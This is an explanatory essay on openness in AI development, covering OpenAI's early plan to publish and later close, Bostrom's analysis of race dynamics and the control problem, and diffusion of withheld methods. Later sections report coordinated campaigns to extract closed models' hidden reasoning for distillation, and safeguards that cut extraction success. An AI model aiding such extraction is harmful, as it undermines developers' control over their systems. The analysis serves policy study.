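# Short-term and long-term effects of openness in AI development

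## What openness in AI development covers, and where the idea of closing later came from

Openness in AI development means that AI developers share what they know or have built with people outside their organisation. Academic researchers routinely publish papers, post their code and build on one another's results. The companies that now train the most capable systems have had to decide how much of this practice to keep. One common view is that developers should share freely while systems are weak, since sharing speeds up useful work and spreads the benefits, but share less as systems approach the level at which a failure of control or deliberate misuse could be catastrophic. Others hold roughly the opposite view, that some or all kinds of openness matter more as systems become powerful, because outsiders can't check a secret project and its owners may gain too much power.

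Some of this disagreement comes from treating openness as a single choice, when a developer makes several and can be open in some but not others.

| What the developer shares | What outsiders can then do |
|---|---|
| Methods: the algorithms, training recipes and design findings behind a model | Build something similar, if they have the computing power, data and staff |
| Code: the programs that train or run the model | Skip much of the engineering, and see details that a paper leaves out |
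| Data: the text, images and other examples the model learned from | Check what went in, or train another model on it |
| Weights: the learned numbers that make up the trained model | Run the finished model and modify it |
| Safety techniques: ways to test, train or contain a model so that it does less harm | Make their own systems safer |
| Capability results: what the model can do, including dangerous things | Judge how far the developer has got |
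| Goals and plans: what the developer means to build, when, and under what rules | Criticise, prepare or compete |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in the abstract of *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016): source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. It has no separate entry for weights, which are now central to the debate. In the paper, Bostrom also considers whether the best degree of openness changes over time.

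### Methods, weights and the difference between them

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very long calculations. An input, such as a question, is converted into numbers, and layers of multiplication and addition turn those numbers into an output. The weights are the numbers the network multiplies by, and they start out more or less random. During training, a program runs an enormous number of examples through the network and adjusts each weight slightly to bring the output closer to the desired one. By the end, the weights hold what the model has learned, and they are stored in files that anyone with access can copy.

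The methods are what the developer had to know to produce those files, such as how to arrange the layers, what mix of data to use, how much to adjust the weights at each step, and what to do when training goes wrong halfway through. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. The argument about closing is mostly about these companies' methods and weights, because nobody else has anything as capable to release.

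An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. If the company that releases it keeps the training data private, a hobbyist with good enough hardware can still run the model. A start-up can train it further on legal contracts, and someone with bad intentions can train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. But none of them can find out which books or websites the model learned from, tell whether a high exam score reflects ability or exam questions in the training data, or rebuild the model from scratch. Calling such a model "open", or promising to become less open, is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says which of the seven things they mean.

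A published paper leaves the recipient with more work than released weights do. Someone who reads the paper still has to collect data, pay for chips, write code and find the settings that the paper left out. In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) pointed out that a neural network's results can be hard to reproduce even from the paper, because hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training starts) are hard to tune and computing set-ups differ. She concluded that papers and data were more essential to research and less dangerous to share than code. Someone who downloads weights skips nearly all of this work, because the developer has already paid for the training. They need only enough hardware to run the model.

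That makes weights more dangerous to release than methods for many purposes, but a good method stays useful for longer. A set of weights is one model at one level of ability and will soon be dated, whereas a good method can go into every later model. Rivals with large computing budgets gain most from a paper, so a developer who mainly fears a race with other companies has reason to hold back methods first. If it mainly fears criminals or terrorists, it has reason to hold back weights first, because people without such budgets gain most from them.

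Krakovna also separated technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. She proposed splitting the code as well. A developer could publish the objective function, which specifies what the system should aim for, and withhold the part that makes it good at achieving that aim. Outsiders could then judge whether the aim represents society's values without being able to copy the system. The proposal is a bit dated, since a few lines of objective code would reveal little about how a present-day language model will behave. But the distinction behind it still holds, because developers can increase transparency, meaning disclosure that lets outsiders judge their systems, risks and plans, while sharing less copyable technology.

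### Alexander's attack on OpenAI's founding plan

The early history of the idea of closing later is fairly well documented and mostly concerns OpenAI. A group of researchers and investors announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company co-chaired by Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and to share any patents with the world.

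Six days later Scott Alexander attacked the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was responding partly to an interview in which Altman had gone further than the announcement and said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Altman argued that if many people have AI, the many well-meaning ones can contain the occasional bad actor, and that the danger is a single AI far more powerful than anything else.

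Alexander thought this was the wrong fear. He asked readers to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a big enough lead to finish testing. If Dr. Good publishes as he goes, he loses that lead. He works out the principles and holds off building the dangerous system until he has done his tests, but Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and runs it first, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon it is used.

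The argument depends on two assumptions, both of which Alexander acknowledged. The first is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to superhuman ability in roughly weeks. The second is that the control problem is difficult, meaning it is hard to get a system that is more capable than its makers to do what they intended and to accept correction when it doesn't. He granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, there will be many roughly equal AIs, the important question will be who owns them, and OpenAI's plan will make the most sense.

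Alexander then considered the harms that openness might prevent, such as a monopoly, a widening gap between rich and poor, or a company stronger than the state. He thought competition, cheap copying and government regulation would deal with most of them. Only a very fast takeoff could let a company outrun the government, he argued, and in that case it would be a mistake to give everybody the research. This is the weakest part of the essay, because he assumes the government would notice in time and want to act, and he is almost casual about what happens if it doesn't. On the whole he would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google, but he didn't consider the difference comparable to human extinction. People who favour openness because they fear concentrated power will not accept that weighting.

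An early reply opposed secrecy instead. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard (2016) defended a petition that included a call for open source AI. He said he wanted overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. His discussion of takeoff began with the scale of computing resources that the first human-level AI would require. This is a good point on which to question Alexander's story, because its Dr. Amoral already owns a supercomputer. If few people have one, publishing the plans would help fewer careless builders than the story suggests.

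Alexander argued that AI should not be open source at all. He mentioned delayed sharing only near the end, where he hoped that OpenAI's leaders would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly", but he did not propose a schedule.

### The emails of 2 January 2016

The schedule appears in an email exchange two weeks later. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, started the thread, according to a document from the later lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI over the company's direction, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Hassabis told Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for safety and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for counter-arguments. He also ran OpenAI's main rival, so he had a competitive reason as well as a safety reason to want OpenAI to reconsider.

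Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered. He fairly summarised Alexander's argument and didn't dispute it: given a hard takeoff, and given that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes things easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis wrote, according to the time stamps.

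Sutskever's email, written on a Saturday morning, is limited evidence of a deliberate plan. Altman had already told Musk in an email of 20 November 2015, before OpenAI's launch, that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Sutskever added an explicit statement of the timing rule and a reason for the open phase that OpenAI had not put in its announcement.

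Another problem with Sutskever's answer is that his policy works only if the crucial knowledge comes late, yet he accepted Alexander's scenario, in which it comes early. Alexander had suggested that researchers might need only a few basic principles, enough for an AI about as clever as a cow, and could then reach superintelligence by adding more simulated neurons. If he was right, the early results are the dangerous ones, and closing after publishing them would be too late.

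### The Charter, and two sets of reasons

OpenAI soon said something similar in public. On its early mission page, which is undated but from a time when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI pledged not to keep information private for private benefit. It also said that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

The better-known statement is in the OpenAI Charter of 2018, which sets out principles for the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under a commitment to provide public goods, OpenAI wrote that it then published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The second half of the sentence, which is often left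 out when it is quoted, adds that OpenAI expected the same concerns to increase "the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". OpenAI therefore expected to share less of some things in the table above and more of others. Sutskever had not made this distinction in his email, and wrote only of withholding "the science".

The Charter and Sutskever's email both connect closing with danger, though Sutskever only implied the connection. They also give different reasons for being open in the first place. The Charter treats publishing as a public good that OpenAI owes to society, while the email treats it as a way to hire people. Both reasons can be true at once, and for the first few years they lead to the same behaviour, so an outsider watching OpenAI publish papers could not have told which one motivated it. Later, a developer that publishes as a public service should stop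 when publication becomes dangerous, but one that publishes to attract staff may stop once it can hire without publishing, which could be long before any danger.

The recruitment clause became an embarrassment when the emails came out. Musk sued in early 2024, alleging that OpenAI had become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*). OpenAI (2024) answered with a blog post that quoted Sutskever's email as evidence that Musk had understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI. The quotation in the body of the post stopped just before the words about recruitment, but they were public by the next day, when the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted them. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic.

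One parenthetical remark isn't enough evidence for "mostly." In March 2016 OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine's fact-checker, saying that giving research away was the best way to benefit the world in the short term but might not be later, when a technology could be dangerous. So the safety reason was there from the start, alongside the convenient one. The trial didn't settle which mattered more, because the jury found in 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

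### What the plan left unsettled

Sutskever expected developers to become less open as they got "closer to building AI", and the Charter says only "in the future". Neither text gives a date, a test or a level of ability, so a developer can decide that the time has come early if secrecy benefits it, or that it hasn't come yet if releases bring in users and staff.

How to change is just as unclear. Someone has to choose which of the seven things to withhold and in what order, and it matters a great deal whether rivals would work out a withheld method within months.

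Outsiders would have little reason to believe a developer that announced a plan to close later. Krakovna observed that it is rather difficult to verify how much technical information a company shares, or to enforce either openness or secrecy. The research director had sent Musk the plan in writing, and Musk agreed to it in one word, but eight years later he went to court over how it had turned out. Competitors and governments had only the published version to judge by.

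## Bostrom's argument that the best degree of openness changes over time

Sutskever's email and the OpenAI Charter both said that OpenAI would share less later, but neither explained why research published early wouldn't still help the wrong people when the danger came. Nick Bostrom offered an explanation in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published as a technical report in 2016 and in the journal Global Policy in May 2017. His explanation takes up one paragraph near the end of the paper, but it depends on the rest because he reaches a different verdict for each period he considers.

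Unless he says otherwise, Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and insights, as soon as practicable. He asks what would happen if developers became somewhat more open in this sense than they already were.

### The short and medium term

In the short term, releasing existing AI work lets more people use it at almost no extra cost. Economists call software and knowledge about algorithms non-rival goods because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. If a company develops a better way to read medical scans, a hospital can copy the method and the company can still use it, though it may lose a sale. Bostrom expected the gain from sharing to be small because so much AI research was already public.

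Over a period long enough for new research to turn into products, sharing could also change how much research companies do. A company that can't keep an idea to itself can't charge much for it, and may spend less on developing new ones. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have treated this as a trade-off, in which monopolies raise the price of existing products but their profits fund new ones.

Bostrom's answer depends on who makes the decision. If a law or professional norm pushed every developer towards openness, they would all lose some of the profit from their ideas, and total investment might fall. Some reasons to invest would remain, because copying takes time and the originator keeps a head start. A company may also own something that gains value from the idea, such as a mine whose ore becomes worth digging with a new technique, even if other mines use the technique too. Researchers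 like to publish because it shows their skill to employers, the motive Sutskever had mentioned to Musk. Developers would also waste less effort on patent disputes and repeating one another's work. Bostrom couldn't tell whether these benefits would make up for the lost profits, and he called the effect of a general rule ambiguous.

If a single laboratory is more open than is profitable, its competitors keep their incentives and gain its ideas, so progress probably speeds up. But Bostrom cited an economic model by Saint-Paul in which, for some settings, philanthropic research drives out so much commercial research that growth falls. He still thought the effect was plausibly positive, especially for theoretical work and process improvements.

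OpenAI's early publishing was a decision of this second, more favourable kind. A government that required all developers to publish while their systems were weak couldn't rely on the same reasoning.

Bostrom thought faster AI progress would be beneficial in the short and medium term. He noted that self-driving vehicles might eventually save many of the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year. He listed military uses, surveillance and lost jobs as concerns, but he expected economic growth to outweigh them, as it had with earlier automation. He acknowledged that this estimate was largely an extrapolation from the past, so it depends on AI resembling earlier technologies for a while.

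### Three routes to the long-term effects

Bostrom judged the long-term value of openness by its effect on two problems. One is the control problem, which Alexander had also worried about. The other, which he called the political problem, is how to get the people or institutions that command very powerful AI to use it for the common good. He identified three ways openness might affect these problems: it may speed up AI development, make the race between developers closer, and let more outsiders take part.

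Faster development leaves less time to solve the control problem. More openness may also help capability research more than safety research, because safety researchers would share most of their work anyway. On the other hand, an AI far more able than humans might protect humanity from engineered pandemics or nuclear war, and developing it sooner would shorten the time people live with those risks. Bostrom gave the effects of faster development little weight, because he didn't expect a marginal increase in openness to change the speed of progress very much.

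Bostrom took outside engagement more seriously. Secrecy keeps outside experts from improving either a system's safety or its capability, but he gave two reasons why safety might gain more from their help. A team gets less objective feedback about its system's safety than about its ability, so it can fool itself more easily about safety. Outsiders also have less to gain from a more capable product, while safety benefits everyone, so they may put more of their effort into safety. The second reason could reverse for an unusually conscientious team, which might only dilute its work by letting others in, though Bostrom added in a note that most teams will consider themselves unusually conscientious whether or not they are.

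Bostrom gave the most weight to closer competition. Developers who share algorithms and code can still differ in computing power and data, but sharing removes one large source of difference between them, so more of them will be close to the lead when the first superintelligent system is within reach.

### Why a leader without a lead can't slow down

Bostrom considered a case in which designing, building and testing a way to control an AI takes six months after the rest of the system is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can do this work and still be first, but if it is only two months ahead, a rival will catch up long before the work is done and may launch without doing it. The developer cannot always do the work in advance, because some control mechanisms may depend on details of the finished system. The more teams are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without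 safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to.

Control methods that make a system worse at its job raise the same difficulty. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead can accept the slower speed for a while and use the time to look for a more efficient safe design or reach an agreement with other developers. Without that lead, it has to choose between using the slower system and staying ahead.

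This argument draws on a mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams differ in capability and each choose a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

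If all the teams know how capable the others are and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning is then worth roughly s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

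At the highest enmity the model allows, e = 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.5 chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If it publishes its methods and its advantage shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Adding teams also raises the risk in this version of the model. With e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average chance of disaster of two thirds for two teams and five sixths for five.

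These results aren't forecasts, since the model assumes a single all-or-nothing race in which more safety always means less speed. But unlike the six-month example, the model makes the leader's safety depend on its lead divided by the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce enmity. If publishing halves both the lead and the enmity, the leader is as careful as before. Bostrom also wrote in 2017 that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share in the benefits even when they lose. He didn't estimate whether this effect would outweigh that of a smaller lead.

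There is also a little behavioural evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants took the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that they also reacted to their opponent's last move. This supports the general claim that competition, and not only a taste for risk, makes people careless. But it complicates the case for closing, because secrecy keeps rivals behind. Unless the leader is certain to finish first, secrecy might give its rivals a reason to cut corners while they still have a chance of winning.

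*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race makes developers more secretive and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Early openness that makes the race closer could therefore lead to secrecy even if nobody decides that safety now requires it, and developers might then withhold their safety research too.

### Whether closer competition at least spreads power

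A clear advantage of closer competition is that a single developer is less likely to end up with all the benefits, which Musk had given as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom accepted that openness makes such a monopoly less likely, but he was much less persuaded that many AIs would keep one another in check. Systems built from the same published code may all have the same flaw. He also pointed out that competition among many humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

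Bostrom also worried about a world with too many independent powers. If a future technology makes attack much easier than defence, each additional group that has it increases the chance that someone will use it, and a few groups can agree on restraint more easily than many. For these reasons, he judged that if the main goal is to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), the political effects of a closer race were probably also bad on balance.

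It isn't obvious which groups openness would bring into the race. Bostrom thought that if computing power is the bottleneck, as Hibbard suggested in a reply to Alexander, openness favours those who are already rich and powerful. If ideas are the bottleneck, openness helps small groups, which he explained with a simple model. Suppose building an AI takes k separate ideas. If a lone researcher has probability p of finding each one in time, and a large team has a higher probability q, then the team is (q/p)^k times as likely to find them all.

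If one researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea, a team of ten has a 65% chance. When five ideas are missing, the team is more than 11,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. When other people have published four of them and only one is missing, the team is about 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Publishing can therefore give a small and careless group a real chance of beating large laboratories, if it can also pay for the computers. In 2017, Bostrom thought it unclear which bottleneck would matter.

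### How the verdict depends on whose interests count

Much of Bostrom's argument depends on whose interests count. Someone might care about the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Or they might count the wellbeing of all generations equally, including people who will exist only if things go well, which Bostrom called an impersonal and time-neutral view.

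The person-affecting view weighs heavily against delay, because almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and those people would miss out if superintelligent AI could greatly extend life. Closer competition also looks better on this view, as Bostrom explained in a note. For any one person, getting some share of an immensely rich future matters far more than the size of that share, and a close race makes it more likely that most people get something. This gives people who hold the view reason to favour openness about methods until quite late.

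Someone who counts all generations equally will care much more about whether humanity gets through the transition to advanced AI than about a delay of a few years, which is tiny compared with the length of the future that could follow. They will therefore place a high value on the leading developer's ability to stop and fix problems near the end of development, and on withholding methods whose release would take that ability away.

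The disagreement about the final stage may be narrower than the 2017 paper suggests. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applied the person-affecting view to a case where people now have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching at once and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. At 97%, average remaining life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have without launching.

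That number comes from a choice that nobody faces. When Bostrom allowed for waiting, and assumed that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, a pause of months or a few years just before launch was best across a wide range of settings. He found a pause relatively attractive when the leader uses some or all of its lead for extra precautions. So people who care only about those now alive also have a reason to want the leader to have a lead, though not a very long one. He added that it was unclear who was currently ahead, and that any lead was a few months. The six months of control work in his older example might already take longer than the leader's lead allows.

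In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the 2026 paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and he wrote about the prospect of AI killing him before he turns 65. A person-affecting view evidently doesn't commit everyone alive to wanting AI developed quickly.

### What would have spread anyway

In his discussion of science and source code, Bostrom wrote that if the critical period is reasonably far off, whatever a developer publishes now would probably have spread widely by then anyway. His main argument against sharing, that it makes the race closer at the end, might therefore not apply to present-day research. A developer could then get the near-term benefits of openness and avoid the long-term drawback by starting open and becoming closed at the right time.

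Bostrom gives no formula, but a simple one, devised here for illustration, makes it easier to see what the argument needs. Let t be the date on which a developer could publish a method, T the start of the critical period, and d the diffusion time, or how long the method would take to reach rivals if the developer withheld it. Rivals get a published method at t and a withheld one at t + d. If t + d falls before T, they have it by the critical period either way and publishing costs no lead. If it falls after T, publishing costs the developer the months between T and t + d, during which it would have had the method to itself. For a method published before the critical period, then:

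lead lost = max(0, d − (T − t))

Here "max" means the larger of the two values, so the loss is never below zero. The table gives the lead lost, in months.

| Diffusion time | Published 60 months before the critical period | 24 months before | 3 months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 36 months | 0 | 12 | 33 |

If withheld methods take 12 months to reach rivals, publishing with five years remaining doesn't reduce the developer's lead, while publishing with three months remaining reduces it by nine months. These figures illustrate Bostrom's argument. In the top row, where rivals get the methods within three months, publishing gives up little lead at any stage, but secrecy never gains the developer more than three months, so it can't provide six months for control work. The plan therefore depends on the diffusion time, which must be short compared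 with the time remaining today and long compared with the time that safety work will need at the end.

The lead a developer loses by publishing also depends on T, the time until the critical period, which nobody knows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the critical period is 3 months away and a 90% chance that it is 60 months away. If rivals would need 12 months to match the unpublished work (d = 12), the expected loss from publishing is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.9 months of lead. That loss seems small compared with the benefit of years of shared research.

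The average loss of 0.9 months is misleading, though, because the developer has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing nine months, which is longer than all the control work takes in Bostrom's example. If the harm comes from not having enough time at the end, that 10% chance matters more than the average. A developer could therefore reasonably decide to stop working openly while it still thinks the critical period is probably years away.

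### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each method separately, but ideas build on each other, which weakens the claim that early results would have spread anyway. Suppose a rival needs a year to rediscover each of three ideas and can't start on one until it has the previous one. The rival needs three years if the leader withholds all three ideas, but only one if the leader publishes the first two while they seem harmless and withholds the third. A developer can therefore build up a lead by starting secrecy early, and it loses most of that lead if it waits until the last step. How much this matters depends on whether rivals work through the same sequence or reach the third idea by another route.

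Publishing may also bring T closer. Suppose the critical period is 14 months away and d is 12 months, so publishing appears not to reduce the developer's lead in that period. If the published method speeds up the whole field and the critical period arrives in nine months instead, the developer loses three months of lead and everyone else loses five months of preparation. Bostrom gave speed little weight because he was considering marginal increases in openness. That is reasonable for a single paper, but less clearly so for a policy of publishing nearly everything for years, as OpenAI first announced it would.

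Assuming a single diffusion time is another simplification, because some people will get a withheld system sooner than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled this for the release of a finished AI model. He gave skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and ordinary defenders, such as people who maintain software, different rates of finding a substitute. In his baseline, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. These assumed figures illustrate his main result that, under restriction, adversaries have the capability for longer than defenders whenever they find substitutes faster.

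Commey's third group is opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but have almost no other way of getting one. Their d in the formula is practically unlimited. Bostrom's argument is about rival developers who would have worked out a method themselves, and it barely covers people who never would have. This gap in the argument is much bigger for weights than for methods, because opportunists can rarely use methods.

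Commey also treats the delay as random, with the same chance of a breakthrough or leak at every moment, which is more realistic than a fixed date. This changes the arithmetic very little. If a withheld method takes 12 months to spread on average, the expected loss from publishing x months before the critical period is 12 × exp(−x/12). That is 9.3 months when x is 3 and less than a tenth of a month when x is 60.

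The formula also doesn't cover how early openness affects the developer's later choices. Bostrom noted that it may be easier to switch from closed to open than from open to closed. He also noted that openness is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI if the developer can reverse it.

### Which kinds of openness the timing argument covers

The argument applies to scientific results and source code, and in Bostrom's view largely to data as well, though sharing data also raises privacy concerns for users. He wanted developers to be open throughout about their safety techniques, goals, values and governance. He called sharing safety techniques "unambiguously good", so long as it doesn't lead to too much openness of other kinds. Openness about goals, values and governance, he argued, should help the projects whose aims appeal to most people, and rivals who trust one another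 feel less pressure to cut corners.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) similarly argues that developers have to be open about their beliefs, actions and plans if others are to trust them, though some information should stay private for safety or security. It suggests several ways to be open while revealing little technology, such as explaining decisions about what to release or letting outsiders visit the laboratory.

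Bostrom argued that openness about AI capabilities helps governments and the public prepare by showing them what systems can do and will probably do soon, but that in some models it also makes the AI race worse.

Krakovna's August 2016 post is an early summary of this argument. She read the paper as saying that openness about strategic information is probably good in both the short and the long term, while openness about technical information is good in the short term but can be bad in the long term because it intensifies the race. This is a fair summary of the main argument, but her two categories don't quite match Bostrom's conclusions. She counted forecasts and timelines as strategic information, but Bostrom has reservations about sharing those in the journal version. Safety techniques are technical information, but he wanted developers to share them at every stage.

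The exception for safety techniques may be hard to apply. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. A developer that publishes the technique helps its rivals build safer models, but also helps them catch up. Bostrom's condition about spillover covers this case, but he doesn't say how much spillover is too much.

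## How long withholding a method delays rivals

The case for starting open and closing later depends on how long withheld methods take to reach rivals. Nobody can observe this directly, since a company that has worked out a competitor's secret has little reason to announce it. Researchers have instead measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Most recent estimates fall between three and seven months, so secrecy seems to delay rivals only briefly. But rivals can take more or less time to learn a method than to match the models that use it.

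### How a withheld method gets out

Rivals can rediscover a method on their own. They have read the same earlier papers, and when a competitor's product does something new, they learn that it is possible and roughly where to look. An engineer who changes jobs also remembers what worked and, just as usefully, what didn't. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's closest rivals. Someone may also leak a design detail, or steal the code or the weights. Evidence about how quickly methods spread through staff moves, leaks and theft is mostly anecdotal, because the people involved usually want to hide what they passed on.

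Rivals can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, for example to make a cheaper version. A company that distills a competitor's model gets some of its abilities without learning how the competitor produced them.

These channels operate at the same time, so the overall delay is shorter than the delay through any one of them. In Commey's model, each channel has its own average waiting time, and an outsider gets a substitute through whichever delivers first. If the channels are independent, their rates add up. Suppose rediscovery and staff moves would each take 24 months on average, and distillation 12. The monthly rates are 1/24, 1/24 and 1/12, which sum to 1/6, so the average wait is six months. Blocking distillation would double it to 12. These waiting times are invented, but they illustrate why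 a developer may gain much more by closing its fastest channel than by closing a slow one.

### Attempts to copy hidden reasoning

Distillation is the channel with the most recent evidence, nearly all of it from companies that object to the practice. OpenAI's 30 September 2026 post, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes attempts to extract the reasoning that its models write before they answer, which OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that this reasoning can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes it especially valuable for training another model.

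The extraction activity began on 1 July at a low volume. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, though OpenAI said the requests were "not necessarily successful". The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports a wider cluster of more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI had shut down by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but couldn't tell whether everyone involved belonged to one group. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

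Anthropic had made similar accusations in February 2026 against Moonshot and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China's Ministry of Commerce said the US government's later allegations lacked factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique.

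Even if every account of the attempts is accurate, it's hard to know how much they helped. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave open-weight models the first few words of closed models' hidden reasoning. Kimi K3 in particular continued in a very similar way, while a DeepSeek model showed no such similarity to Anthropic's Claude Opus. The researchers cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

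A developer can slow distillation by making a model's hidden reasoning harder to extract. In an internal test, OpenAI found that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Distillation also can't start until outsiders can use the model, so a company can prevent it by keeping its best system for internal use. Today's lags are therefore a poor guide to how long rivals would take to catch up if developers stopped selling access to their most capable models.

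### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The best-known case with clear dates began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to good results. It also published charts showing that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. It withheld the details of the training and hid the model's raw reasoning, so rivals knew the general approach but not which problems OpenAI had trained the model on or whether it graded every step or only the final answer.

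DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on its training. The training method was surprisingly simple. DeepSeek gave its existing language model, V3, problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The model attempted each problem several times, and training favoured the attempts that scored better than the others. In a version called R1-Zero, the researchers left out the worked examples of reasoning that developers would normally provide first, and the model still learned to reason at length.

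*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, treats R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it had not fully caught up with the best closed models. An index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks. On this index, the full version of o1 from December 2024 scored 142.8 and an updated R1 from May 2025 scored 142.2, a difference within the margin of error. So DeepSeek had a working version of the method within four months of o1's preview, and roughly matched o1 within about eight months.

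In this case the method mattered far more than computing power. Epoch's table lists V3 at 133.1 points and the updated R1 at 142.2, though R1 used only about a fifth more computing power in total. That nine-point gain is larger than the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

It's less clear how DeepSeek arrived at the method. According to Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had copied one of its models to build R1, and told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models for distillation. Those outputs could have helped with parts of the training. But the central step in the published recipe rewards correct answers and doesn't need another model's reasoning to imitate, so it's at least plausible that DeepSeek rediscovered that step.

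The four months are counted from o1's release, but OpenAI must have had the method working before then. Counted from OpenAI's discovery, diffusion took longer by an unknown amount, and rivals had no product to study in those earlier months. After DeepSeek published the method, it was no longer a secret. Three other Chinese developers, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, released open-weight reasoning models later in 2025, and nobody can say how long they would have needed without R1. The value of withholding a method therefore depends heavily on how soon the first rival willing to publish rediscovers it, which may be much sooner than the average rival would.

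### The lag between closed and open-weight models

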